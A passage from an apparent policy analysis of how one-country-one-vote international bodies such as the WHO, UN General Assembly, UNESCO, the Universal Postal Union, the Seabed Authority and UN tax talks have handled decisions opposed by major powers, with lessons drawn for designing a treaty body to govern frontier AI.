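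While still a member, the United States also rejected the amended International Health Regulations, which require governments to report dangerous outbreaks. It had proposed changes to the regulations in January 2022, under Biden, according to WHO. The Assembly adopted a large set of amendments by consensus in June 2024. These created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and added provisions on fair access to health products and on financing. Under Article 22, they would bind every member that did not object by 19 July 2025.

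On 18 July Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that the United States had rejected the amendments, citing national sovereignty. The amendments took effect that September for the states that had not objected. The Assembly could bind members that stayed silent, as intended, but any government could stay out by objecting.

The loss of American money did much more damage to the WHO. The United States had given about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, roughly a sixth of the organization's income. Most of this was voluntary, so the Assembly had no say over it. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, cut from a first proposal of $5.3 billion, and raised membership fees by 20 per cent, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records. China promised $500 million over five years, which per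 year is about a sixth of what the United States had been giving. In November 2025 the WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff, more than 2,000 posts, by the middle of 2026. Other donors were cutting aid too, so the American withdrawal did not cause all of these losses.

An assembly with equal votes could thus finish the main text of a treaty without the United States, its largest funder, and raise the fees of the members that stayed. But it could not make the United States supply money, outbreak data or vaccines. Weighted voting could not have forced a state that had left to pay either, although more votes might have given the United States a stronger reason to stay.

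### Did the American absence help?

The other countries may have reached agreement because the United States had left. Negotiators had failed to agree in May 2024, when the United States was taking part, and succeeded less than three months after Trump ordered its negotiators to leave. Because the talks required consensus, his administration could have held up the text until the deadline passed. Its departure also gave other governments a reason to show that they could still cooperate. Indonesia called the treaty "a timely victory we so desperately need".

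This plausibly explains the final push to agreement, but it explains less about the treaty's content. The United States was only one of the countries defending drug companies, and the others still won the argument over technology transfer. They have also spent nearly a year and a half disagreeing with developing countries about the annex without American help. The American absence probably removed a government that might have blocked the treaty, but it did not settle the conflict between countries that supply samples and countries that make vaccines.

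It may even have made that conflict harder to settle. European governments have less reason to accept strict obligations for their own companies if American competitors can avoid them. But an American company could still sign a contract with the WHO, and might want to if it needed samples it could not get elsewhere. Because the treaty works through contracts, it can have some effect in countries that never ratify it, as long as their governments do not stop the companies from delivering.

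### An AI treaty without a leading country

A two-thirds majority could adopt a treaty on AI without the United States, China or both, just as the Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement. A pandemic treaty without the United States would still be useful, because manufacturers in Europe, India and China could supply vaccines under it. An AI treaty without the United States would achieve less, because frontier AI is more concentrated than vaccine manufacturing. On Epoch AI's figures, even if every other country joined, the treaty would cover at most 28 per cent of AI computing power.

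Such a gap would do the most damage to a limit on training dangerous models. Vaccine doses delivered under the Pandemic Agreement help people even if American companies deliver none. But if the parties to an AI treaty stopped training a certain kind of model and American companies continued, the parties would still face many of the risks and would have given up the benefits of building such models themselves.

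States without frontier AI also have nothing quite like a virus sample to bargain with, but they do have customers. An AI body could copy the PABS contracts by requiring companies to accept safety tests, or to offer poorer countries cheap access, before selling their models in member states. A company that refused could lose a lot of revenue in India or the EU, but it could abandon most small markets at little cost. Its home government could also forbid it to sign such a contract.

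An AI body could avoid the long wait for ratifications by adopting regulations that bind every member unless it objects. But these would restrain a major power only if objecting carried a penalty, as it can at ICAO. The United States faced no comparable penalty when it rejected the health regulations, and its companies could go on selling medicines abroad.

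## Binding decisions that equal assemblies make: budgets, admissions and postal rates

Equal assemblies make some decisions that the losing side cannot easily opt out of, unlike new WHO health regulations, which a member can reject. The United States has lost such votes on budgets, admissions and postal rates. The General Assembly bills every UN member for its share of the budget, including members that voted against the budget. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, can admit a state over the objections of its largest funder. The members of the Universal Postal Union (UPU) set the rates that post offices charge to deliver each other's mail.

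### Two votes and 42 per cent of the bill

Under Article 17 of the Charter, the General Assembly approves the UN's budget and decides how much of it each member must pay. The Secretary-General proposes a budget, and a committee of financial experts examines it. The Assembly's Fifth Committee then negotiates the final figure. The full Assembly needs a two-thirds majority to adopt the budget.

The Assembly sets the members' shares every three years. The formula starts from national income and gives discounts to countries with low incomes or heavy debts. No member pays less than 0.001 per cent or more than 22 per cent. For 2025 to 2027 the United States pays the maximum and China pays 20.004 per cent, up 4.75 percentage points from the previous period (The Japan Times, 2024). Peacekeeping has a separate budget, to which the five permanent members of the Security Council contribute at higher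 rates. For 2025 the American share is 26.2 per cent and the Chinese share is 23.8 per cent, according to United Nations figures.

The United States and China thus pay 42 per cent of the regular budget and almost exactly half of the peacekeeping budget, and have two of the 193 votes. For 2026, the American share of the regular budget is about $760 million, while a state at the minimum pays about $35,000. States approved the shares in December 2024 by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024).

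### Paying for operations a member opposed

Peacekeeping was the first serious test of this power. In 1956 the Assembly sent a force to Egypt after British and French vetoes had blocked the Security Council. In 1960 the Council authorized an operation in the Congo, which the Soviet Union soon came to oppose. The Assembly charged all members for both operations. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo.

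The Soviet Union argued that only the Security Council could act to keep the peace, and that the Assembly could charge members only for ordinary administration. In the Certain Expenses case of July 1962, the International Court of Justice disagreed by nine votes to five. It reasoned that the Charter gives the Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for peace, and that only coercive action requires the Council. The force in Egypt was there with Egypt's consent, so it was not coercive. Article 17 refers to "the expenses of the Organization" without limiting them to administration, so they include spending on the UN's purposes.

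Under the opinion, an Assembly majority could only recommend that states send troops to Egypt, but it could oblige every member to help pay for them. By the same reasoning, a majority could set up a UN office to monitor frontier AI and charge the United States and China together 42 per cent of its cost, although neither would have to let the office's staff into a data centre.

The opinion was advisory, and the Soviet Union and France still did not pay. Under Article 19, a member loses its vote in the Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly finds that the member could not help falling behind. When the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet Union had passed that limit and France was about to. The United States insisted that the Soviet Union lose its vote, and Moscow hinted that it would leave the UN. The other members avoided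 the issue by adopting only texts to which nobody objected, and the Assembly voted only once that session, on a procedural question, because Albania forced it to.

In August 1965 the United States ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, announced that his country would no longer insist on applying Article 19. He added that if other members could refuse to pay for activities they opposed, the United States reserved the right to do the same.

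Small states have been less able to refuse to pay. In February 2026, at the meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to get back below the limit, according to the United Nations.

### Congress asks for votes in proportion to money

By the 1980s the United States was the member complaining about the majority. It paid 25 per cent of the UN's regular budget, while developing countries had enough votes to decide what the UN spent. In August 1985 Congress passed the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment, which capped American payments at 20 per cent of the budgets of the UN and its agencies unless they gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to their contributions.

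The UN could not do this without amending the Charter, and neither the developing countries nor the Soviet Union had any reason to agree. In December 1986 the members settled for an understanding about procedure. A smaller committee, then with 21 members, would review an outline of the budget by consensus, and the Fifth Committee would try to reach the broadest possible agreement. The Assembly left Article 18 unchanged, so a two-thirds majority could still adopt a budget if the talks failed. Congress loosened its restriction the following year.

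The understanding gave the United States a near-veto over the budget, but only as long as the majority cared more about American money than about winning the vote. The majority has outvoted the United States at least twice, by 142 votes to 1 in December 2007 and by 168 to 2 in December 2020, when Israel also voted against. Both times the United States objected, among other things, to spending on follow-up to the UN's 2001 conference on racism in Durban, which it considered hostile to Israel.

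Withholding money also helped the United States lower its share. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million in arrears on conditions that included a lower ceiling on any one member's share. The Assembly cut the ceiling from 25 to 22 per cent in December 2000. Other governments had already planned their spending for 2001, so the American media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the first year's gap.

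### The budget for 2026

The UN negotiated its 2026 budget while running out of cash. On 1 December 2025, members owed the regular budget $1.586 billion, including $709 million left over from 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*. The United States owed most of this. In early February 2026, it owed about $2.2 billion to the regular budget and $2.4 billion for peacekeeping, although these sums included new bills that did not yet count as arrears.

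The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed to cut spending by 15 per cent and posts by nearly 19 per cent. On 30 December the Assembly approved $3.45 billion without a vote. This was about $200 million more than Guterres had asked for but 7 per cent less than in 2025, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). The UN abolished 2,900 posts at the turn of the year.

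The American delegate welcomed the "leaner" budget and said it saved his country $570 million. He must have been counting other cuts as well, because the American share of the fall in the regular budget, 22 per cent, is only about $60 million. The United States got a smaller UN while owing it more than any other member, and its debts had helped make the cuts unavoidable. That outcome is better evidence of its power over the budget than any vote it cast.

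The members voted on a few items they could not agree on. Russia, speaking for a group of countries, proposed denying money to human rights investigations, including those on Ukraine, Iran and Venezuela. The Fifth Committee rejected the proposal by 85 votes to 14, and the plenary rejected a similar one by 84 to 14. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the Assembly approved revised spending on political affairs and staff assessment (an internal tax on UN salaries) in April 2026 by 97 votes to 6, with 26 abstentions. A third of the membership was absent, but the proposal needed only 69 of the 103 votes cast for or against it.

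In mid-2026, the UN General Assembly approved $446.4 million for the UN force in Lebanon by 137 votes to 4, with 1 abstention, according to the United Nations. The United States voted against the resolution, which included paragraphs about $1.1 million that the UN says Israel owes for shelling a UN compound at Qana in 1996. The American delegate said a funding resolution was the wrong place to settle that claim. Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $5.4 billion UN peacekeeping budget for 2025-2026* (2025) reports that the United States also lost the previous year's vote on the force, by 147 to 3. The United States is still legally required to pay its share of the new sum, about $117 million.

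The UN's accounting rules used to make unpaid dues even more damaging. Suppose the Assembly approved $100 million and members paid $80 million. The UN could spend only $80 million, but it had to treat the unpaid $20 million as savings and deduct it from members' future bills. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* reports that members agreed by consensus to suspend this practice for four years. After the decision, the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, expected to return about $320 million over the next twelve months instead of $1.5 billion. Russia's delegate objected that administrative measures would not solve the problem if states refused to pay, and China's said that the largest contributor must pay in full.

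Article 19 could come up again soon. Its limit is two years of dues, which for the United States come to roughly $4.3 billion at current shares, counting the regular budget and peacekeeping. Whether American arrears pass that limit in January 2027 depends on what the United States pays before then. If they do, the other members will face the same choice about the UN's largest payer as they faced over other members' arrears in 1964.

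### Palestine at the UN and at UNESCO

A state can join the UN only if the Security Council recommends it, which any permanent member can veto, and two-thirds of the General Assembly then agrees. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the Assembly cannot admit a state without the Council's recommendation. Palestine applied in September 2011. The Council did not vote on a recommendation until April 2024, when twelve members supported it, the United Kingdom and Switzerland abstained, and the United States vetoed it.

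The next month the Assembly declared, by 143 votes to 9 with 25 abstentions, that Palestine qualified for membership. It let Palestine sit among the members and propose texts, but it could not give Palestine a vote.

UNESCO has no such veto. To join, a state outside the UN needs a recommendation from UNESCO's Executive Board and a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where each member has one vote. The board supported Palestine's admission by 40 votes to 4, with 14 abstentions. On 31 October 2011 the conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions.

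Palestine needed 81 of the 121 votes that counted and won comfortably, but it would have lost if 40 of the 52 abstaining members had voted no. Britain and Japan abstained, while Germany and Canada voted against with the United States. American allies that disliked the proposal but did not want to vote against Palestine in public therefore helped it pass by abstaining.

American laws from 1990 and 1994 barred the government from funding any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a full member, and they did not let the president make exceptions. UNESCO's members knew about these laws when they voted to admit Palestine. The United States, which paid 22 per cent of UNESCO's budget, immediately cancelled a payment of $60 million. Because the penalty was automatic, the threat was believable, but American diplomats could not offer to restore the money in return for a compromise.

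The United States remained a member but did not pay, so in November 2013 it lost its vote in the General Conference under UNESCO's rule on arrears. The UN General Assembly had been unwilling to take away the Soviet Union's vote over arrears. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in 2017 and left at the end of 2018.

In 2021 UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI without the United States. Congress allowed funding for UNESCO again in December 2022, after officials had warned that China was gaining influence there in America's absence. Members approved the country's return in June 2023 by 132 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it.

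The second Trump administration gave notice in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO again, and cited Palestine's membership among its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. It should hurt UNESCO less than the 2011 funding cut did, because American money now makes up about 8 per cent of the agency's total budget, down from about a fifth.

Palestine's admission probably only partly explains these exits. The United States had also left UNESCO in 1984, long before Palestine joined, and did not return until 2003. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations, and that September the United States gave notice that it was leaving a European anti-corruption group. Lee (2026) reports in *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift away* that the administration accuses such bodies of exceeding their mandates,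 being inefficient or failing to adapt to American policies.

American pressure did not reverse Palestine's admission to UNESCO, but it may have discouraged other agencies from following. Palestine is still only an observer at the UPU, according to the union's *About the Universal Postal Congress* (2025).

### The price of a parcel from Shanghai

When a seller in Shanghai posts a small parcel to Virginia, China Post carries it to the United States and pays the US Postal Service a fee, called terminal dues, to deliver it. The Universal Postal Union (UPU), which dates from 1874 and has 192 members, sets the rates at congresses where each member has one vote.

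The old rates did not depend on the cost of delivery in the destination country (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The UPU sorted countries into groups, partly by income per person, and post offices in poorer groups generally paid less. This mattered little when most foreign mail consisted of letters, but it became expensive once Chinese companies began selling directly to customers abroad and posting the goods individually.

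In 2015 Paul Misener, an Amazon executive, told Congress that sending a 100-gram parcel to Fairfax, Virginia, cost at least $1.94 from a town in North Carolina but only $1.12 from Shanghai (quoted in the magazine Reason). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Postal Service's losses on incoming foreign mail rose from $66 million in 2012 to $135 million in 2016, mainly because of small packages from China. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, put the annual cost much higher, at around $500 million. GAO's *International Mail* (2024) notes that cheap delivery also benefited American consumers.

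The US Postal Service could not charge more on its own. USPS (2018) said that it did not set the UPU's default rates but had to apply them. In October 2018 the United States gave the UPU a year's notice that it would leave. The White House said the United States wanted to set its own rates by January 2020 and would withdraw the notice if negotiations succeeded.

The UPU normally changes its rates at a congress held every four years, but by June 2019, 128 members, exactly the two-thirds required, had voted by post to hold a special congress in Geneva that September. The table shows the options at that congress. The members began with Option B because it was furthest from the existing system.

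| Option | Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B | Every country may set its own rates from 2020 | Rejected on 24 September by 78 votes to 57, with 9 abstentions |
| C | Existing rates rise faster, and countries may begin to set their own between 2021 and 2025 | Became the basis for Option V |
| A | Planned increases come sooner, and all countries join a single rate system in 2020 | Dropped after the members agreed on Option V |
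| V | Countries that receive the most mail may set their own rates from July 2020, others from January 2021 | Adopted on 25 September without a vote |

The United States had preferred Option B, and China voted against it. According to the UPU, the ballot was secret, as it is in ICAO's Council elections. If eleven opponents had changed sides, Option B would have passed by 68 votes to 67.

The next day the members agreed on Option V. The UPU's director general had started consulting governments two days before the congress opened, and the UPU's *Factsheet* (2019) traces the compromise to Option C. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of foreign mail a year, including the United States, could set their own rates first. If they did, the countries sending them mail could do the same in return. The agreement limited how fast rates could rise each year and protected countries that send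 very little mail, most of them poor.

China's postal authority expected to pay almost three times as much in terminal dues, but also to receive more for delivering foreign mail in China. The United States lost the only recorded vote on rates, but then won the right to set its own rates, only six months later than it had demanded. It withdrew its notice.

GAO found that the Postal Service's international mail fell from about a billion items in 2017 to 355 million in 2022. Postal officials blamed the drop mainly on the higher rates, although the pandemic and new customs rules also contributed. The service no longer lost money on this mail, but other countries raised their rates in return, so American companies that sent goods abroad paid more. In 2025 a congress in Dubai voted to let countries gradually set their own rates for larger parcels too, according to the UPU.

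The United States has since found a way to reduce foreign mail without the UPU's agreement. The UPU's members can vote on what post offices charge each other but not on customs duties, and in August 2025 the United States ended the duty exemption for low-value parcels from all countries. Arete News' *U.N. postal agency warns tariffs and conflict shrink global delivery routes* (2026) reports that American customs changes have reduced international shipments and concentrated the remaining traffic among fewer countries.

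### Why the postal compromise held

The postal dispute was easier to settle than the one at UNESCO because prices can change by degrees. Members could give the United States higher rates at once, phase them in elsewhere and exempt the smallest senders. They also had a year to negotiate, and an American withdrawal would have disrupted mail for everyone. At UNESCO, members had to either admit Palestine or refuse it, and the American laws ruled out a bargain after the vote.

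Budgets are also easy to divide, which helps explain why the Assembly usually agrees on a total without a vote. But a member can stop paying after the budget has passed, and the UN can do little to a major power that does. The UN was in financial trouble in 2025 even though its members had approved its budgets by consensus, so bargaining before a decision does not guarantee that members will carry it out.

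The United States' bargaining power in the postal dispute came from the amount of mail it received, and its share of the UPU's budget played little part. UPU members choose their contributions from a set of classes, a system that WAICO has adopted, and the United States pays a far smaller share of the UPU's budget than of the UN's.

Disputes in an AI body could resemble those over postal rates or Palestine's admission to UNESCO. Members could compromise over a limit on training frontier models by raising the threshold or delaying the date, much as Universal Postal Union members did over rates. It would be harder to compromise over admitting Taiwan as a full member, and China might well respond as the United States did when UNESCO admitted Palestine.

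## Treaties adopted against states that held the technology or the money

Unlike a UN budget, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a majority can adopt one without the states that matter most to it. This happened with the Pandemic Agreement, and majorities have also tried it with treaties on deep-sea mining, nuclear weapons and international tax.

### Mining the deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps of metal-rich rock, called nodules, lie on parts of the Pacific floor several kilometres down. In the 1970s only a few groups of companies, mostly from the United States, western Europe, Canada and Japan, were developing the technology to collect them. Most of the nodules are outside any country's waters, and in 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed there "the common heritage of mankind".

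A UN conference negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention from 1973 to 1982. The delegates agreed to vote only after exhausting all efforts to reach consensus. Adopting a text then required the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, including a majority of all the states taking part in the session. On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a vote and opposed the convention, but the conference adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted no, for reasons that had little to do with mining. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany abstained, while China, France and Japan voted in favour.

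The United States accepted most of the Convention, which also covers navigation, fishing and territorial waters, but objected to Part XI, on seabed mining. This part created the International Seabed Authority, whose "supreme organ" was an assembly with one vote for each member. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value. The Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, the company had to sell it the technology on fair commercial terms. Members also had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine.

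The Reagan administration also disliked the rules for changing the system. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, the members would hold a review conference. If they still disagreed five years later, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments, which would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified. A state that joined the Convention could therefore be bound by mining rules it had voted against and refused to ratify.

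### The revision of 1994

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and several industrial states agreed to respect one another's mining claims. France and Japan signed the Convention but delayed ratifying it. In November 1993 the Convention received the 60th ratification it needed to enter into force. Nearly all the ratifications came from developing countries, which were about to run a mining authority without most of the companies that might mine or the governments that could pay for it.

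The UN's secretary-general had started informal talks to solve this problem in 1990. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Its official purpose is to implement Part XI, but it prevails wherever the two conflict. It cancelled the compulsory sale of technology, the duty to finance the Enterprise and the power to impose amendments on unwilling members.

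The agreement also moved power from the assembly to a council of 36. The assembly can now only accept the council's recommendation or send it back, on the budget and on anything else within the council's remit. If the council cannot reach consensus, it needs a two-thirds majority, but a majority within any of several groups of members can block the decision. The largest consumers of the metals, the largest exporters of them and the largest investors in seabed mining each have a group of four. Three members of one such group can therefore defeat a decision that the other 33 council members support.

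The agreement further protected investors by requiring a two-thirds majority of the council, including a majority in every group, to reject a mining plan that the Authority's experts recommend. It also reserved a council seat for the state that had the largest economy in 1994, the United States.

Germany joined in 1994, Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. The industrial states had won nearly everything they wanted on mining by staying out. But developing countries gave up less than it seemed, because metal prices had fallen since the 1970s and nobody expected to mine soon, so the revenue and technology they conceded were far off. They might have held out longer if companies had already been making money from the seabed.

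### American licences outside the treaty

The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on joining the Convention. Joining would require the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under the 1980 law, including for international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days.

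The US ocean agency, NOAA, later certified the company's exploration application, an early step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued in September 2026, complaining that NOAA had not published the documents behind its decision, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expected decisions on its exploration licence and a commercial mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals, said in June that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" with the rules, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

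In November the administration also awarded its first exploration leases for deep-sea minerals, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). But that area is in American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

The Authority now has about 170 members and has signed some thirty exploration contracts. China's organizations hold more of these than any other country's. Nobody is mining commercially under its rules, because the members have not finished writing them. Its council postponed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

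The Convention forbids its members to recognize mining claims made outside it, so a company with only an American licence could sell its metal in the United States but might have trouble finding lenders or selling abroad. The majority rewrote the treaty more than thirty years ago, largely to bring in the United States, which is now preparing to license mining outside it.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

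States without nuclear weapons had long complained that the nuclear powers were not disarming. The permanent disarmament conference in Geneva works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold separate negotiations on a ban. The negotiations followed the Assembly's rules, so two-thirds of the states voting could adopt a treaty and no state had a veto.

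On 7 July 2017 negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the vote against. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did nearly all the countries that rely on American nuclear protection.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans making, owning, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires its parties to help people harmed by the weapons' use or testing. It took effect in 2021 and had 74 parties by late 2025. On the day states voted to adopt it, the United States, Britain and France announced that they never intended to join. They also denied that the treaty could contribute to customary law. Sweden and Switzerland voted for the text but have not signed it, and Sweden has since joined NATO.

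### Norms, money and warheads

Supporters hoped to make nuclear weapons disreputable, as earlier treaties had done with landmines and cluster bombs, but they never expected the nuclear powers to sign soon. The United States did not join the cluster bomb treaty either, but in 2016 its last manufacturer of the weapons, Textron, stopped making them, citing weak orders and the political climate. Such norms can also weaken when states feel threatened. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Lithuania has left the cluster bomb treaty, and the Baltic states, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty.

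Some evidence suggests that the nuclear ban has affected finance. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including internationally. Campaigners counted 338 financial institutions with significant stakes in these companies in 2021 and 260 in 2024. The treaty may have contributed to this drop, but investors had other reasons to buy and sell arms shares. Investors' decisions also matter less to these companies than to most others, because governments pay for the weapons and will keep ordering them.

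There is no good evidence that the ban has affected arsenals. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that the world total fell from about 14,900 warheads in 2017 to about 12,200 in early 2025. This was mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. China's arsenal more than doubled over the same period, from about 270 to 600. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Arsenals might have grown faster without the ban, but no nuclear power has given up a weapon because of it.

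The treaty's parties seem well aware of this. At their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, they expressed alarm at the growing reliance on nuclear deterrence and the modernization of arsenals, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report. They agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims but did not agree on how to fund it in the long term, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

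The parties adopted their declaration and nine decisions by consensus, which was easier because the states that most disagreed were absent. Five nuclear powers belong to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose review conferences also decide by consensus. Disputes prevented agreement at those conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 (for 2026, see the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). So the nuclear powers have blocked or ignored most disarmament proposals under either voting rule.

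### A tax convention by majority vote

A company can earn large sums from customers in a country where it has no office, and traditional rules give that country little right to tax the profits. For decades the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries, led the work on these rules. In 2021 more than 135 governments agreed in an OECD forum to reallocate the right to tax some profits of the largest multinationals and to set a minimum tax of 15 per cent. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) reports that implementation stalled and that developing countries felt the OECD was still neglecting their interests. It cites an estimate that tax abuse costs lower-income countries $47 billion a year, equal to 49 per cent of their public health budgets, compared with 9 per cent in rich countries.

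Nigeria and the rest of the African Group took the issue to the General Assembly, where the rich countries could not stop them.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Start work on a UN tax convention (committee) | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| December 2023 | The same (plenary) | 111 | 46 | 10 |
| August 2024 | Terms of reference (drafting committee) | 110 | 8 | 44 |
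| December 2024 | Terms of reference and a negotiating committee (plenary) | 119 | 9 | 43 |
| February 2025 | Take decisions only by consensus (negotiating committee) | 42 | 98 | 10 |
| November 2026 | Annual resolution on tax cooperation (committee) | 129 | 3 | 53 |

Regfollower and Orbitax's *UN General Assembly Approves Terms of Reference and Negotiating Committee*, from two tax news services, give the tallies for 2024.

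Before the first vote, Britain tried to change "framework convention" to "framework", which need not be legally binding. The committee rejected the change by 107 votes to 55, with 16 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation*. Nigeria's delegate said it would deny developing countries a voice. Switzerland's delegate warned that many countries would not apply tax rules written by a simple majority.

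The number of no votes then dropped sharply, mainly because EU members began to abstain. Abstaining seems sensible, since they could no longer prevent the negotiations and would have more influence on the text by taking part constructively. By November 2024 the opponents were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

### The fight over the voting rule

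The negotiating committee held its first meeting in New York from 3 to 6 February 2025. On the first day the American delegate, Jonathan Shrier, called the planned convention "unwelcome overreach", said his country would reject the outcome, and invited other countries to join its opposition. He also objected to the move away from consensus (Shrier, 2025, *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*). The American delegation then walked out, and no other delegation followed.

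According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025), the states that stayed spent most of the week arguing about voting rules. The African Group wanted a simple majority whenever consensus failed, so that a few countries could not hold up the talks. The EU, Britain, Japan and others wanted consensus, arguing that a tax treaty is of little use unless the countries where companies and wealthy people keep their money apply it. Norway and Mexico proposed a two-thirds majority as a compromise, and some delegates suggested three-fifths.

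On the last day the chair, Ramy Youssef of Egypt, proposed a text that treated the convention and its protocols differently. France, Italy, Malta, the Czech Republic and Britain tried to replace it with a consensus rule and lost by 98 votes to 42. The committee then adopted the chair's text without objection, although Japan and Israel dissociated themselves from it afterwards.

Under this rule, the committee must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, it can adopt a protocol by a two-thirds majority. For the convention itself, the United Nations' *Draft decision submitted by the Chair* (2025) specifies no majority and only recalls an Assembly rule that bodies like this one follow the procedure of the main committees, which decide by simple majority. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *Unpacking the first organizational session of the UNTC* gives the same interpretation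 of the decision.

The higher threshold for protocols protects the rich countries less than it might seem to. The 98 states that defeated the consensus proposal cast 70 per cent of the yes and no votes, so they could have passed a protocol by themselves that day.

### Talks without the United States

The committee is negotiating a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. Its sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. Bajpai reports that three more sessions will follow in 2027 before the texts go to the General Assembly that September.

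In November 2026 only Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against the annual resolution on the tax talks, according to EconoTimes. Even if all 53 abstaining states had also voted no, supporters would still have had just over two-thirds of the votes. The United States said the proposal sought to replace established tax rules. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the resolution did not describe the committee's work neutrally.

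Despite this majority, the drafts are cautious. In *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax*, Fabricius (2026) found in September that the talks had not resolved fundamental differences. *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026), by Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, lists omissions from the draft convention, including public reports of what multinationals earn and pay in each country and a way to deal with uncooperative governments.

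The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a campaign group's running account of the talks, describes similar complaints in Nairobi. Pakistan said the latest text gave countries no right to tax. Sierra Leone's delegate said the article on very rich people did not ensure effective taxation, only "effective discussion about taxation". Developing countries also disagreed with one another. Brazil wanted a stronger commitment to progressive taxes, Malaysia opposed global wealth taxes, and Iran and the Philippines stressed national control over tax.

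The talks have therefore continued despite the American walkout, but the majority is still not free to write whatever treaty it wants. The treaty's supporters probably still want European countries to ratify, because many multinationals have their headquarters or subsidiaries there.

The United States has meanwhile gained more by bargaining elsewhere. ICIJ's *Trump pulled the U.S. out of global tax agreements and negotiations* (2025) reports that on his first day in office in 2025, Trump declared that the OECD's minimum tax had "no force or effect" in the United States. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the OECD rules to American companies. In January 2026 the members of the OECD forum agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from two of the minimum tax's main rules. Canada had already dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after Trump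 broke off trade talks over it. A UN convention would give governments a firmer legal basis for such taxes but would not protect them from American tariffs.

### What AI has in common with each case

The demands over AI most resemble those over the seabed. Developing countries again want a share of a technology that companies in a few states control, and a voice in the body that governs it. But they would have less bargaining power than they had over mining. A mining company needs a secure claim to its site before it invests billions of dollars, and a claim is less secure if most governments reject it. An American company doesn't need other governments' recognition to train a model in Texas. Delay would also do more harm. The nodules were still on the ocean floor after twelve years of argument, but if a treaty on frontier AI took as long to repair, many generations of models would have been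 released by then.

The Authority's council could nevertheless be a useful model for an AI body. If the leading AI developers had a group of four seats, the United States and China could hold two of them. Neither could block a decision alone, and together they would need one of the other two members to do so. This would still protect them far better than two votes in a full assembly.

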